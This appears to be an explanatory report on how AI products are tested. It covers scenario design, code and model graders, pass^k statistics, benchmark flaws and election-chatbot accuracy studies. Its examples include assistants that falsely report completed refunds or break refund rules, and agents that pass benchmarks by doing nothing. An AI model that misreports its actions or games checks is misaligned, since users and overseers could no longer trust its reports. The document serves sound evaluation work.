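# How AI products are tested: scenario evaluation, human-in-the-loop testing, red teaming and multi-turn stress tests

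## AI products and the three qualities under test

An AI product is an AI model together with the instructions, tools, data, safeguards and interface through which people use it. Examples include ChatGPT and the chat window on an airline's website that can rebook a flight. Companies and outside researchers test whether these products do what they should, whether they do it every time, and whether anyone can correct a mistake. They use four main methods: running the product through written scenarios, involving people as reviewers or users, deliberately attacking the product, and holding long, difficult conversations with it.

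### Why the usual software tests fall short

A conventional software test checks a program's output against a fixed expected result. For example, a programmer gives a function a price of $100 and a tax rate of 8%, and the test fails if the function returns anything other than $108. A test that passes once will normally pass again if the code hasn't changed.

A language model builds its text piece by piece, usually choosing each piece partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats every task as having its own success rate, perhaps 90% for one and 50% for another, so a single pass shows little about how reliably the model will pass again. This limits published research too. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) collected 2,400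 chatbot answers about US elections for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, but ran each prompt only once per model. They warn that the gaps they found between models are indicative, not exact.

Many different answers can also be right. A customer who wants to return a kettle may get a two-line reply or a friendly paragraph, and the product may ask for an order number or find the order by email address. A test that compares the reply with a model answer word for word would fail most of these. Even a test of the final result can be too narrow. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task on which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen. The test marked it as a failure. (The airline might have agreed with the test.)

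The third difficulty is that errors can look like good answers. Ordinary software often fails with a crash or an error message, whereas a language model's wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones. In Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), election officials and other experts rated five models' answers to questions a voter might ask. When asked how to register to vote in Nevada, all five models gave a tidy procedure of four to six steps. All of these answers were wrong, and four left out same-day registration, which the state had allowed since 2019. Across the whole test, the inaccurate answers were longer on average than the accurate ones, and the long answers often seemed plausible at first glance.

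Those models are long obsolete, but the difficulty remains. In October 2026 a polling firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted that it had been making up its data. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good then searched the chatbot answers it had been collecting about that autumn's US elections. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that 869 of them quoted a Wedgewood poll, most with a citation to a well-known site that gathers polls. Of the 122 such answers about the Georgia races, 34 presented the poll as the latest survey, and none that the nonprofit reviewed questioned the pollster. Professional poll-watchers had also believed the numbers, so the mistake was not unique to AI. Still, an answer can quote its source accurately, link to it, and mislead the reader, and a tester who checks only the quotation and the link will pass it.

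### A model is not a product

The model is the trained network that takes in text and puts out text. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute, compares it to an engine. The product, which the institute calls a "system", adds components such as a store of documents to consult, filters on inputs and outputs, and tools that let the model act. The same weakness can then cause different failures. A model that invents facts might give a false historical date in general use, while in a customer-service chatbot it might describe a refund policy that the company never had. If the chatbot can act, it might also pay the wrong refund or report an action that never happened.

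A high score on a public benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models, does not guarantee that a product built on the model is fit for use. Singapore AISI advises testers to access the product as users do, with the same tools, filters, guardrails and memory, but to keep tests away from live systems.

Research on what chatbots tell voters shows why the means of access matters. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe a test of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini. The testers used Google's autocomplete suggestions verbatim as questions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on how, when and where to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the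 wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers to these questions were outdated or wrong, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

What such figures mean depends on which product the testers used. Researchers often use a developer interface, which lets programmers send text to a model from their own software. This interface may lack some of the safeguards on the maker's own website.

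Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) lists several protections that Claude.ai, the company's consumer website, adds to the model. The site's system prompt, a set of instructions included in every conversation, contains directions on political neutrality. A banner sends people with voting questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. Web search, when it is switched on, probably does the most to prevent outdated answers, because a model has no knowledge of events after its training data ends. In Anthropic's own tests, two Claude models searched the web for 92% and 95% of questions about the midterm elections. If a developer builds a product on the model without search, it may give users deadlines from the last election.

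To measure how much these safeguards change the error rate, testers could put identical questions through both interfaces in the same week, several times each, and compare the results. If the error rate were about the same on the website, the missing safeguards would explain few of the errors.

Companies and testers have disagreed about whether tests through developer interfaces reflect the products people use. In 2024 Meta told Proof News that using such an interface made its analysis "meaningless", since the public used a different product, Meta AI, which Meta said mostly sent people to official sources when given the same prompts. Anthropic said that its election pop-up would not appear through the developer interface. Proof News replied that other companies build apps on these interfaces, so voters may use the models without knowing it. A test through the developer interface is good evidence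 about the model and about what others may build on it, but weaker evidence about the maker's own website until someone repeats the test there. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own study, in which they reached five of the six chatbots through developer interfaces.

A product can also change during a study in ways that tests of the underlying model alone would miss. *AI and Elections* (2026), by the US democracy group States United, reports a study of the AI answers in ChatGPT and Google search. Partway through, in early February 2026, Google began replacing its written answers to election questions with bare lists of links. Before the change, 55.6% of Google's answers mentioned a state's official election website, but none did in the new format.

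### What a test records

An invented example is a shop's refund assistant that chats with customers, looks up their orders and applies a 30-day return policy. It issues refunds of up to $100 by itself and passes larger ones to an employee for approval.

To test an AI product, someone first writes a scenario, which describes a user, a goal, a starting state and conditions for success. For example, a customer wants a refund for a $60 kettle that she bought 12 days ago. The shop's database holds the order and no refund. The test succeeds if the database ends up with one $60 refund against that order and the customer knows about it. One run of the product on one scenario is a trial. The transcript is the full record of the trial, including the messages and the tool calls, which are requests the model sends to other software, such as "find this order". The outcome is the state of the world when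 the trial ends. The grader, which may be program code, another model or a person, decides whether the trial passed.

Suppose the assistant's last message to the customer reads "Refunded! You'll see $60 in your account within five days", but the database holds no refund. The outcome is a failure even though the conversation looks excellent. A grader that reads only the messages will probably pass it, but a few lines of code that check the refund table will catch the failure. Anthropic also distinguishes the conversation from the outcome, using the example of a flight-booking assistant that says a flight is booked when there may be no reservation.

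The outcome alone can mislead as well. If a customer asks for $180 back and the database shows the refund, the outcome looks fine even if the transcript shows that no employee approved it. Testers therefore often use several graders on one trial. For a support product that handles refunds, Anthropic sketches a set that checks the database for a processed refund, checks the tool calls for an identity check and an amount of no more than $100, and caps the conversation at ten turns. A model then judges whether the assistant showed some empathy and explained the resolution clearly, which code cannot easily do.

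### Correctness, consistency and recoverability

Correctness means that the product does what the user's task and the product's rules require. A refund on day 45 would please the customer but break the shop's policy, so it would be incorrect. Testers choose how strict the standard is, and their choice greatly affects the results. States United checked the facts stated in ChatGPT's and Google's answers against official sources and found no errors in the main round of its study. Yet 88.9% of ChatGPT's answers about who was running for governor left out declared candidates. De la Fuente and colleagues created a separate grade for such cases, for answers whose main point is right but which could still get a voter's ballot rejected or make the voter miss a deadline. Of the answers to routine questions in English, 16% received this grade.

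Consistency means that the product does what is required every time someone runs the same or an equivalent task. The usual measure is pass^k, the probability that all k trials succeed. Asking for a registration deadline in English and in Spanish are equivalent tasks, because the deadline is the same. But de la Fuente and colleagues found that 71% of chatbots' answers to routine questions were accurate and complete in English and only 55% in Spanish. Every chatbot they tested did worse in Spanish.

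Recoverability is the ability of a product or its user to notice an error, undo it and still finish the task. The election banner on Claude.ai is a modest example. It doesn't correct a wrong date in the answer beside it, so it wouldn't change an accuracy score, but it gives the voter somewhere to catch the mistake.

A product can have one of these qualities and lack the others, as three versions of the invented refund assistant show.

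- **Correct on one run only.** The assistant refunds the kettle as it should. On the next run of the same scenario it picks the customer's other order, a toaster, and pays for that instead. Its message does not name the order, and the shop has no means of calling the money back.
- **Consistent but wrong.** The assistant counts only working days towards the 30-day limit. A customer who comes back on day 35 gets a refund that the policy forbids, on this run and on every other, and since nothing flags the payment, nobody reverses it.
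- **Recoverable but unreliable.** The assistant often picks the wrong order, and not always the same wrong one. But it shows the customer the item and the amount, with a button that cancels the refund for the next hour. She sees the toaster, cancels, chooses the kettle and gets her $60.

The working-days assistant is consistent in the everyday sense but fails the definition above. It should fail, because a tester who only compared its runs with one another would find perfect agreement and might mistake that for quality. A shop might well prefer the clumsy assistant with the cancel button to this one.

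### The four methods

The methods differ mainly in who supplies the input and who judges the result. In scenario evaluation, testers write the situations and set the grading conditions in advance, and code, a model or a person grades each trial against those conditions. In human-in-the-loop testing, either experts judge the product's outputs or users bring their own requests, and what the users manage to do shows whether the product works. In red teaming, human or automated attackers supply input meant to make the product break its rules, and a grader decides whether each attempt succeeded. In a multi-turn stress test, a person or a simulated user (a model that plays the customer) keeps up a long, awkward conversation, and a grader judges both the whole conversation and its outcome.

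The methods overlap. A red team may need twenty messages to talk the refund assistant into a payment it should refuse, which makes the attack a multi-turn test as well, and a person may grade a scenario that ran automatically. De la Fuente and colleagues combined several approaches in one study, writing 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading ones, built around false or disputed claims, for each of ten states. A model first graded the answers to the ordinary questions, and seven analysts then graded them by hand. A model also graded the answers to the leading questions, and analysts checked a 5% sample. The chatbots refuted the false claims at high rates. But the researchers asked each question separately, and they note that real users who hold such beliefs are likely to argue back, which could shift a chatbot toward those beliefs.

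## Writing scenarios from real use

A use case is a job that an organisation wants an AI product to do, such as handling refunds. It is too broad to test directly, because it includes both a customer with a receipt and a simple request and a furious customer who missed the refund deadline by a day. Testers have to break it down into scenarios, which they can do by asking people who know the work or by collecting past failures.

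### Asking the experts

*Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that starts with experts. The researchers, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Carnegie Mellon University, tried it on the American financial industry. They sent a worksheet to 17 experts and then met them online, usually for an hour, with two to four people from each organisation.

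The worksheet has six fields: the use case, the sector, the users, the intended outcomes, the expected impacts (good and bad) and the measures of success. The users field includes indirect users, who don't use the product themselves. If a loan officer uses AI to assess an application, the applicant is an indirect user. For the invented refund assistant, the customer is a direct user, and the bookkeeper who has to account for a wrong payment is an indirect one.

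These conversations produced six use cases, including reporting suspicious transactions to the authorities and supporting call-centre staff. The researchers then had a model, Claude Sonnet 4, expand each use case in three rounds:

1. The model wrote titles and one-sentence descriptions. One of the call-centre scenarios was "Escalation decision support", in which an AI recommends when to pass a customer's problem to a specialised department.
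2. For each approved title, it added the direct and indirect users, intended outcomes, benefits, risks and measures of success.
3. It wrote a short story about someone using the product, and an objective for the testers, who in this case would be red teamers.

After each round, the researchers reviewed the output and adjusted their prompts. Two of them checked every scenario. They considered the review of titles and descriptions critical because everything later builds on them. The process produced 107 scenarios.

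The team also wrote a rubric for judging whether a scenario is ready for use. Its eight headings cover questions such as whether the story gives testers enough detail to understand the product, what it assumes about an attacker's abilities, and whose perspective might be missing. The researchers have not yet formally tested the rubric with experts.

They also report no trials of an AI product on the 107 scenarios, so nobody knows whether a product that does well on them would do well in a bank. That may be hard to find out because, for example, banks often can't tell whether a report of suspicious activity helped the police.

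The scenarios also depend on which experts were interviewed. All of them suggested internal uses of AI, and several stressed that their industry "can't get it wrong" with customers. The 107 scenarios therefore start from uses by bank staff, although banks may most fear mistakes made directly to customers.

A scenario in this form is a brief for a human tester. Running it automatically also requires the data the product will find and the conditions for a pass. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) used a model to write templates with a customer's goal, a starting state, a target state, the expected tool use and the success criteria. The model then added invented names and phone numbers and paired the scenarios with personas, such as efficient, frustrated or vague customers.

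This gave 1,800 candidates. A second model generated the conversations and a third rated them. The researchers kept the top 500 in which the second model had succeeded. This filtering should remove many broken scenarios, but it may also remove some that were merely difficult, which are often the most useful.

### Collecting failures

Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Teams can begin with what they already check by hand before a release. If the product is live, they can take tasks from the bug tracker and support queue, starting with the problems that hurt users most.

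A set this small works early on because early changes tend to have large effects. If a new prompt takes the refund assistant from 12 passes out of 30 to 24, the improvement is clear without a statistical test, but a change from 27 to 28 could easily be luck. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* suggests much larger sets for research on how AI affects users' wellbeing: at least 100 distinct items for complex conversations and at least 1,000 for single questions. Those figures are for studies that other people will rely on, whereas a product team may only want to know whether its latest change helped.

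The delivery company DoorDash turns its support records into scenarios. Gong and Bamba (2026), in *Inside DoorDash's one-click simulation and evaluation platform for support chatbots*, explain that each transcript becomes exactly one scenario, so testers can trace any simulated conversation back to the original case. A model extracts the customer's story, manner and type of problem. The order details go into a mock server, which answers the chatbot's requests for data without touching live systems.

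DoorDash also compared its simulations with real use in a test of its chatbot's order-status feature, where 46% of 302 simulated conversations escalated, against 44% of 175 real ones. This is encouraging, but with samples of this size, the true rates could still differ by about ten percentage points. Similar totals could also hide differences in which customers needed escalation. *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a redesign cut the chatbot's false statements by 90% in simulation and that the improvement carried over to live traffic, but it gives no live figure.

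A company can collect real requests before its customers see the product. Dropbox's *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* explains that the company drew test questions for Dash, its AI search tool, from the logs of employees using it at work. Dropbox anonymised the most common queries and ranked them. Employees are a convenient source, but they probably know the product's vocabulary better than most customers do.

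Consumer Reports' *A Responsible Approach to Generative AI Development* describes how the US product-testing organisation tested AskCR, its question-answering assistant. Before each release, staff ran almost 400 questions through AskCR, including past customer questions and ones the organisation did not expect anyone to ask. For the first sets, at least two people agreed on each reference answer.

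The unexpected questions covered subjects such as guns. Consumer Reports doesn't review guns, but it wanted AskCR to have a considered answer ready. Repeated testing also revealed a problem that a reader might never have noticed. AskCR was answering some questions, including one about motor oils, from the underlying model's general knowledge when it should have used the organisation's own articles.

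### A complete scenario

Suppose the invented shop's support queue contains a complaint from a customer who asked for a refund on her kettle and got one for her toaster. A tester could turn it into this scenario:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| User | A polite customer who answers questions when the assistant asks them |
| Goal | To get her money back for the kettle |
| What she knows | Her email address and what she bought, but not the order number |
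| Opening message | "Hi, I'd like to return my kettle. Can I get a refund?" |
| Starting state | A $60 kettle, bought 12 days before the trial; a $45 toaster, bought 20 days before the trial in a separate order; no refunds on either |
| Conditions for success | One $60 refund against the kettle order; no refund for the toaster; the customer knows the item and the amount |

The dates in the scenario are relative to the day of the trial. A fixed purchase date would work for a few weeks, until the kettle passed the 30-day limit and an assistant that behaved correctly started to fail the test. DoorDash avoids this problem by shifting the timestamps in old cases so that the intervals between events stay the same.

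### Checking the scenario itself

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that when a company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on tests that someone built. The same is true of a claim that a refund assistant has improved, and the score is unreliable if the test scenarios are wrong.

Anthropic considers a task good if two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on whether the product passed. Suppose a customer bought her kettle 33 days ago but received it 28 days ago. One of the shop's employees might count from the purchase and refuse the refund, while another might count from the delivery and pay it. The tester can't use this scenario until the shop decides which date its refund policy counts from. Finding the ambiguity is useful because the assistant would otherwise have to guess.

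Ambiguity has affected well-known tests too. τ-bench is a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks whose settings include an airline and a shop. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks. In some of the shop tasks, the customer wanted to "pay with the credit card" but had several cards on file.

Testers should also write a reference solution, a worked example that should pass every check. In the kettle scenario, the assistant asks for the customer's email address, finds both orders, refunds $60 on the right one and tells her so. If this solution fails, the scenario or the grader is at fault. Anthropic also warns that when a leading model fails a task in all of many trials, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard.

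Finally, the grader must check only for things the product could have known were required. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, found a task that asked for a script without saying where to save it, although the tests looked for it in one particular place. It would be equally unfair to fail the refund assistant for not sending a confirmation email that neither its instructions nor the customer had mentioned. The customer doesn't have to state the return policy, as long as the assistant can find it elsewhere.

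Such flaws are common. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for a cleaned version of τ-bench's airline tasks lists 26 of the original 50. The researchers excluded the rest for problems such as wrong answer keys and dates in the past. Some excluded tasks required the agent to cancel flights when the policy forbade it, so a product could lose marks for obeying the rules. τ-bench's makers have since adopted many corrections that users suggested, according to Sierra's *Advancing agent benchmarking to knowledge and voice*.

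Models make similar mistakes when they write scenarios. Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, examined model-written airline tasks whose expected behaviour fitted the policy poorly. Some of the "correct" answers added steps that weren't in the policy, skipped a required confirmation or included a banned action. In one task a customer wanted to cancel a booking, but the answer key had the chatbot begin by helping to modify it.

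In *Agent Seer*, Karumuri and Vemula (2026) generated scenarios from descriptions of an AI agent's tools. The most common fault in the imperfect scenarios was a wrong value in a tool call. In the shop example, this would be like calling the right refund tool with the toaster's order number. A reviewer who checked only the tool names would miss the error.

Some researchers filter scenarios by running models on them. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), which tests whether agents respect needs that users leave unsaid, kept a scenario only if the reviewers agreed on it unanimously, at least one leading model passed it completely and at least one failed. The pass is good evidence that the scenario is solvable. But the filter removes scenarios that every model passes, so a score of 50% on such a set wouldn't mean that a product fails half its users. A shop should keep its easy scenarios, because most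 customers probably have easy requests and a later change to the product may break them.

### When the right action is no action

If a refund is the correct outcome in every scenario, an assistant that refunds everyone will get a perfect score. A scenario set therefore also needs cases where the behaviour under test should not occur.

When Anthropic built tests for web search in Claude.ai, it included questions that require a search, such as the weather, and questions the model should answer from what it already knows, such as who founded Apple. A model tested only on questions that require a search may end up searching for almost everything. Finding the right balance took many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests.

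In its guidance on wellbeing, Anthropic asks researchers to measure needless refusals as well as harmful answers, since a chatbot could avoid giving harmful answers by refusing to answer anything.

For the refund assistant, the most informative test cases come in pairs, one on each side of a rule. The assistant should grant a $60 refund requested on day 30 but not one requested on day 31. It can pay a $100 claim by itself but must send a $101 claim to an employee. Another useful case is a customer who only asks how returns work. The assistant should explain the policy without issuing a refund.

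A balanced set won't resemble the shop's real traffic, where late claims may be rare, so the shop should look at the results for payments and refusals separately.

### Variations and coverage

A tester can vary the kettle scenario in four ways. The wording might be plain ("I'd like a refund for my kettle"), clipped ("kettle. money back pls") or indirect ("this kettle isn't really what I wanted"). Microsoft's *Evaluating output quality* recommends using the language of real users, not the company's names for its features, and including short requests that lack context. The customer might be calm, angry or chatty. She might give all the necessary details, leave out the order number, or own two kettles and not say which she means. The shop's rules might allow the refund or forbid it.

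Only the last kind of change should affect the outcome. An angry customer on day 12 should get the same outcome as a calm one, and if she doesn't, the assistant has failed to be consistent.

With three options for each of the four factors, there are 81 combinations. A method from ordinary software testing, called pairwise testing, reduces the number by requiring only that every pair of options appears together at least once. Nine scenarios are enough here:

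| Wording | Customer | Missing detail | Claim | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Calm | None | $60, day 30 | Refund |
| Plain | Angry | Order number | $60, day 31 | Refuse |
| Plain | Chatty | Which kettle | $180, day 12 | Employee decides |
| Clipped | Calm | Order number | $180, day 12 | Employee decides |
| Clipped | Angry | Which kettle | $60, day 30 | Refund |
| Clipped | Chatty | None | $60, day 31 | Refuse |
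| Indirect | Calm | Which kettle | $60, day 31 | Refuse |
| Indirect | Angry | None | $180, day 12 | Employee decides |
| Indirect | Chatty | Order number | $60, day 30 | Refund |

The case for this method rests on research at NIST between 1999 and 2004. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* explains that one or two factors caused most of the software failures in those studies, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. Pairwise testing can miss failures that need three or more factors. If the assistant fails only when an angry customer without an order number claims $180, none of the nine scenarios will reveal it. NIST therefore recommends covering combinations of four to six factors when testers need strong assurance.

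This evidence comes from conventional software. A language model's results vary between runs, so each row needs several trials. It's also unclear whether a model's failures depend on so few factors. Pairwise testing is a sensible way to choose scenarios on a limited budget, but it gives less assurance than it does for ordinary code.

Testers can also measure how much of the product's policy their scenarios cover. Koren and colleagues list each item in a policy and count it as covered if a customer wants something it forbids in at least three tasks. On the 50 airline tasks in τ³-bench, the corrected successor to τ-bench, coverage was 31% with one model as the judge and 46% with another. The gap between the judges shows that the measure is rough, but on either figure most of the policy had little or no testing. A shop could do this count by hand because its policy is short.

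*Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) compared sets of 10 to 100 automatically generated safety tests for AI agents. Larger sets revealed more kinds of unsafe behaviour, but each increase in size added fewer new kinds than the one before. The paper describes complete coverage as unattainable in practice.

A bigger grid is also limited to the factors that someone thought to list. One DoorDash scenario, taken from a real transcript, concerns a customer whose order arrived without three cookies and the pulled pork. Missing items are easy to invent, but this customer had also already reported the problem, the app said the report was under review, and the restaurant wasn't answering. In the simulated conversation, the customer asked why the report was still under review, and the chatbot replied only that this was "the current status in the system".

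Shopify, which makes software for online shops, has moved away from trying to anticipate every interaction. In *Building production ready agentic systems*, its engineers describe sampling real conversations with merchants and basing their criteria on what they find. Real wording matters as well as real problems, because simulated customers don't always behave like human ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares the two and warns that tests with simulated users may make chatbots look better than they are.

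But logs contain only the requests that people have already made, and a new product has no logs. A serious fraud may not appear in them until it has cost the shop money. DoorDash therefore alters the mock data to create fraud cases and high-value refunds that its earlier test systems couldn't handle, and Consumer Reports tests AskCR with questions about guns.

Microsoft advises teams to keep adding the kinds of requests they see in real use. The refund assistant's testers might find a customer whose bank has already returned her $60 after she disputed the charge. The assistant would refund her again because the order is 12 days old and the shop's database shows no refund, and this would count as a success in the original kettle scenario.

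## Scoring scenario runs and measuring consistency

With the scenarios written, a program can run them. Suppose the invented shop runs the kettle scenario against its refund assistant eight times. Each trial follows the same steps:

1. **Reset.** The program restores the test database to the scenario's starting state.
2. **Start the product.** It opens a new conversation with the assistant, which has the same instructions, tools and settings that customers get.
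3. **Play the scenario.** It sends the opening message, and a simulated user answers the assistant's questions.
4. **Record the transcript.** It saves the whole exchange, including whatever the tools return.
5. **Grade.** The graders compare the database and the transcript with the conditions for success.
6. **Repeat.** It resets the database and starts again.

If the order lookup breaks halfway through a test, the assistant will fail for reasons unrelated to its own behavior. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) recommend detecting such interruptions and stopping the test.

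### Code graders and model graders

A code grader can score most of the kettle scenario by checking the refunds in the database. It gives the same run the same score every time and costs almost nothing to use.

The last condition, that the customer knows the item and the amount, is harder to check with code. A program could search the assistant's messages for "kettle" and "60", but it would pass "I can't refund the $60 for your kettle" and fail "You'll get sixty dollars back for it". Zhu and colleagues warn about negations like the first, and about answers that list every possibility so that one is sure to match. They found that faulty text matching inflated agents' scores by 5.2% on WebArena, a test of agents that use websites.

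A model grader receives the transcript and a question, such as "Did the assistant tell the customer which item it refunded and how much she will get?" It can handle any wording, but it costs more than code, may give different verdicts on the same transcript, and can be wrong, so testers have to check it against human judgement.

Anthropic advises grading with code wherever possible and with models where grading requires judgement. It suggests using a separate model grader for each quality and letting it answer "Unknown" when the transcript doesn't contain enough information. The grader's question also needs to be specific, because the grader may interpret a vague one like "Was the assistant helpful?" differently on each run.

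Testers must then combine the verdicts. In the kettle scenario, a trial should pass only if every check passes, because a clear and friendly message doesn't make up for a missing refund. Anthropic also recommends partial credit, since an assistant that identifies the problem and verifies the customer before failing is better than one that fails immediately. This helps developers see progress, but the customer still doesn't get the refund, so the shop should report partial credit separately from the share of trials that passed.

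### Grading the outcome or the path

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) grades mainly by outcome. When a conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one the correct actions would have produced. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed. This works because each task is designed to have only one correct final database state.

Scoring the result lets the agent reach it in any valid way. Anthropic found that requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls makes tests too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't anticipate.

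But an agent can produce the correct outcome without behaving correctly. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent in their test could return an item without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy, and still pass. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could also pass some of the same benchmark's airline tasks by doing nothing, because those tasks ask for something the policy forbids and the database should stay unchanged. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent built on GPT-4o.

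The nine-scenario grid for the refund assistant has this weakness too. Three of its scenarios call for a refusal, and a silent assistant would pass all three if the grader checked only that no refund was issued. The grader should also check that the assistant explained the refusal to the customer. Running a do-nothing assistant through the whole set is an easy way to find such gaps before anyone relies on the scores.

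A reasonable compromise is to grade the assistant's steps only where the shop has a rule about them. The order of the database lookups doesn't matter, but an employee must approve a $180 refund before the assistant pays it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a model to check full τ-bench transcripts for broken rules of this kind, including unauthorised changes and missing identity checks. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models they tested.

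### pass^k and pass@k

Suppose the assistant passes six of its eight kettle trials. Its success rate is 75%, but the shop may want to know the probability that the next three customers with this request will all get the right result, which is called pass^3. Pass@3 is the probability that at least one of three trials succeeds.

If a tester runs n trials and c of them succeed, the estimates are:

pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

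pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The first formula gives the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial passed. The second gives 1 minus the share in which every trial failed.

For the kettle trials, n = 8, c = 6 and k = 3. There are 56 ways to choose three trials from eight, and 20 of these groups contain only passes, so pass^3 is 20/56, or about 0.36. Only two trials failed, so every group of three includes at least one pass, and the estimate of pass@3 is 1. Success still isn't certain, because with a true success rate of 75%, all three trials would fail about 1.6% of the time.

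Cubing the success rate instead of using the formula overstates pass^k on average. Here it gives 0.42 instead of 0.36. Cubing is correct when the tester knows the true rate, but six out of eight is only an estimate, and a lucky set of trials raises the cube by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that the equivalent shortcut for pass@k understates the result.

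The two measures suit different products. A programmer can ask a coding tool for ten solutions, run the tests on each and keep one that works, so pass@10 is informative. A customer who receives $45 for the toaster can't choose the best of three attempts. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for products like customer service, where every attempt counts. The measure is demanding at high values of k, since an assistant that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of serving 100 customers without a mistake.

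An average success rate can also hide how the failures are spread. Here are two versions of the refund assistant, taking the success rates as known:

| | Kettle refund | Refusing a late claim | Average | Average pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.42 |
| Version B | 100% | 50% | 75% | 0.56 |

Version B is more consistent overall, and its developers know where to look for the fault. The shop might still prefer version A, because version B mishandles half of all late claims. A single number for the whole set, even pass^k, doesn't replace the results for each scenario.

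Yao and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4o, now long obsolete, passed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single trial, but its pass^8, the chance of passing a task on all eight trials, was about 25%. If it had the same 61% chance of passing each task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

Rabanser and colleagues use a different measure of consistency. For a task with success rate p, their score is (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. Six passes out of eight give 0.25. They designed the score to ignore correctness, so the assistant that always miscounts the 30-day limit would score 1. Testers still need pass^k to measure whether the product reliably does its job.

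By this measure, consistency remained low across the 15 models tested, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The overall reliability score, which also covers reworded requests, technical faults and how well the models predict their own success, improved only slightly, although accuracy rose considerably. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. The study used only two benchmarks, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors.

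### How much a small set can show

Suppose the assistant passes all 50 independent trials of the kettle scenario. An assistant that failed 6% of the time would still have about a 4.5% chance of doing this (0.94^50 ≈ 0.045). By the usual 95% standard, the result rules out only failure rates above about 6%. If the shop handles 1,000 such requests a month, the assistant could still make about 60 mistakes.

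When no trial fails, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. The shop would need about 300 trials with no failures to rule out a rate above 1%.

The most common formula for error bars fails badly with few trials. It relies on the central limit theorem, which describes averages of large samples, and it gives an error bar of zero when every trial passes. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the formula on simulated data with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. For small sets, the paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older method designed for pass-or-fail data. Standard software includes both.

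For six passes out of eight, the Wilson interval runs from about 41% to 93%, which gives a range of 7% to 80% for pass^3. Eight trials are enough to show that the assistant has a problem with kettles, but too few to measure how bad it is.

The trials must also be independent. Ten trials on each of five scenarios are not 50 independent pieces of evidence about the shop's customers, because all ten trials of a badly handled scenario may fail together. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing test results, cites earlier work in which error estimates that allowed for repeats were more than three times as large as the usual ones. Learning about other requests takes more scenarios, because more trials only improve the estimate for the scenarios already in the set.

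When developers change the assistant, they can learn more from a small set of scenarios by running both versions on each one and comparing the results scenario by scenario. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies this approach to agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard. It uses statistical tests on repeated runs to identify tasks where an agent has become more or less consistent. An overall pass^k could stay the same even if one task improved and another got worse.

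### Repeating a request and rewording it

Repeating the same input measures how much the assistant's results vary by chance, while rewording it measures how much they depend on phrasing. Suppose the assistant passes five out of five trials when the customer writes "I'd like a refund for my kettle" and none out of five when she writes "kettle. money back pls". The results are consistent for each wording, but pooling the ten trials gives a 50% success rate, which makes the assistant look erratic and hides the fact that customers who write short messages may not get refunds. To detect this, the tester needs to run each wording several times and keep the results separate.

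To separate random variation from the effect of wording, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times unchanged and also with five model-written paraphrases. Where possible, they set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, to zero. Outcomes still varied between identical runs, which the researchers attribute to technical causes such as changing server load. Turning the temperature down is therefore not enough to make a product repeatable, and a test at zero is weak evidence of how a product behaves at a higher setting.

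The models also differed widely in how well they coped with paraphrases. The newest ones generally showed modest improvements.

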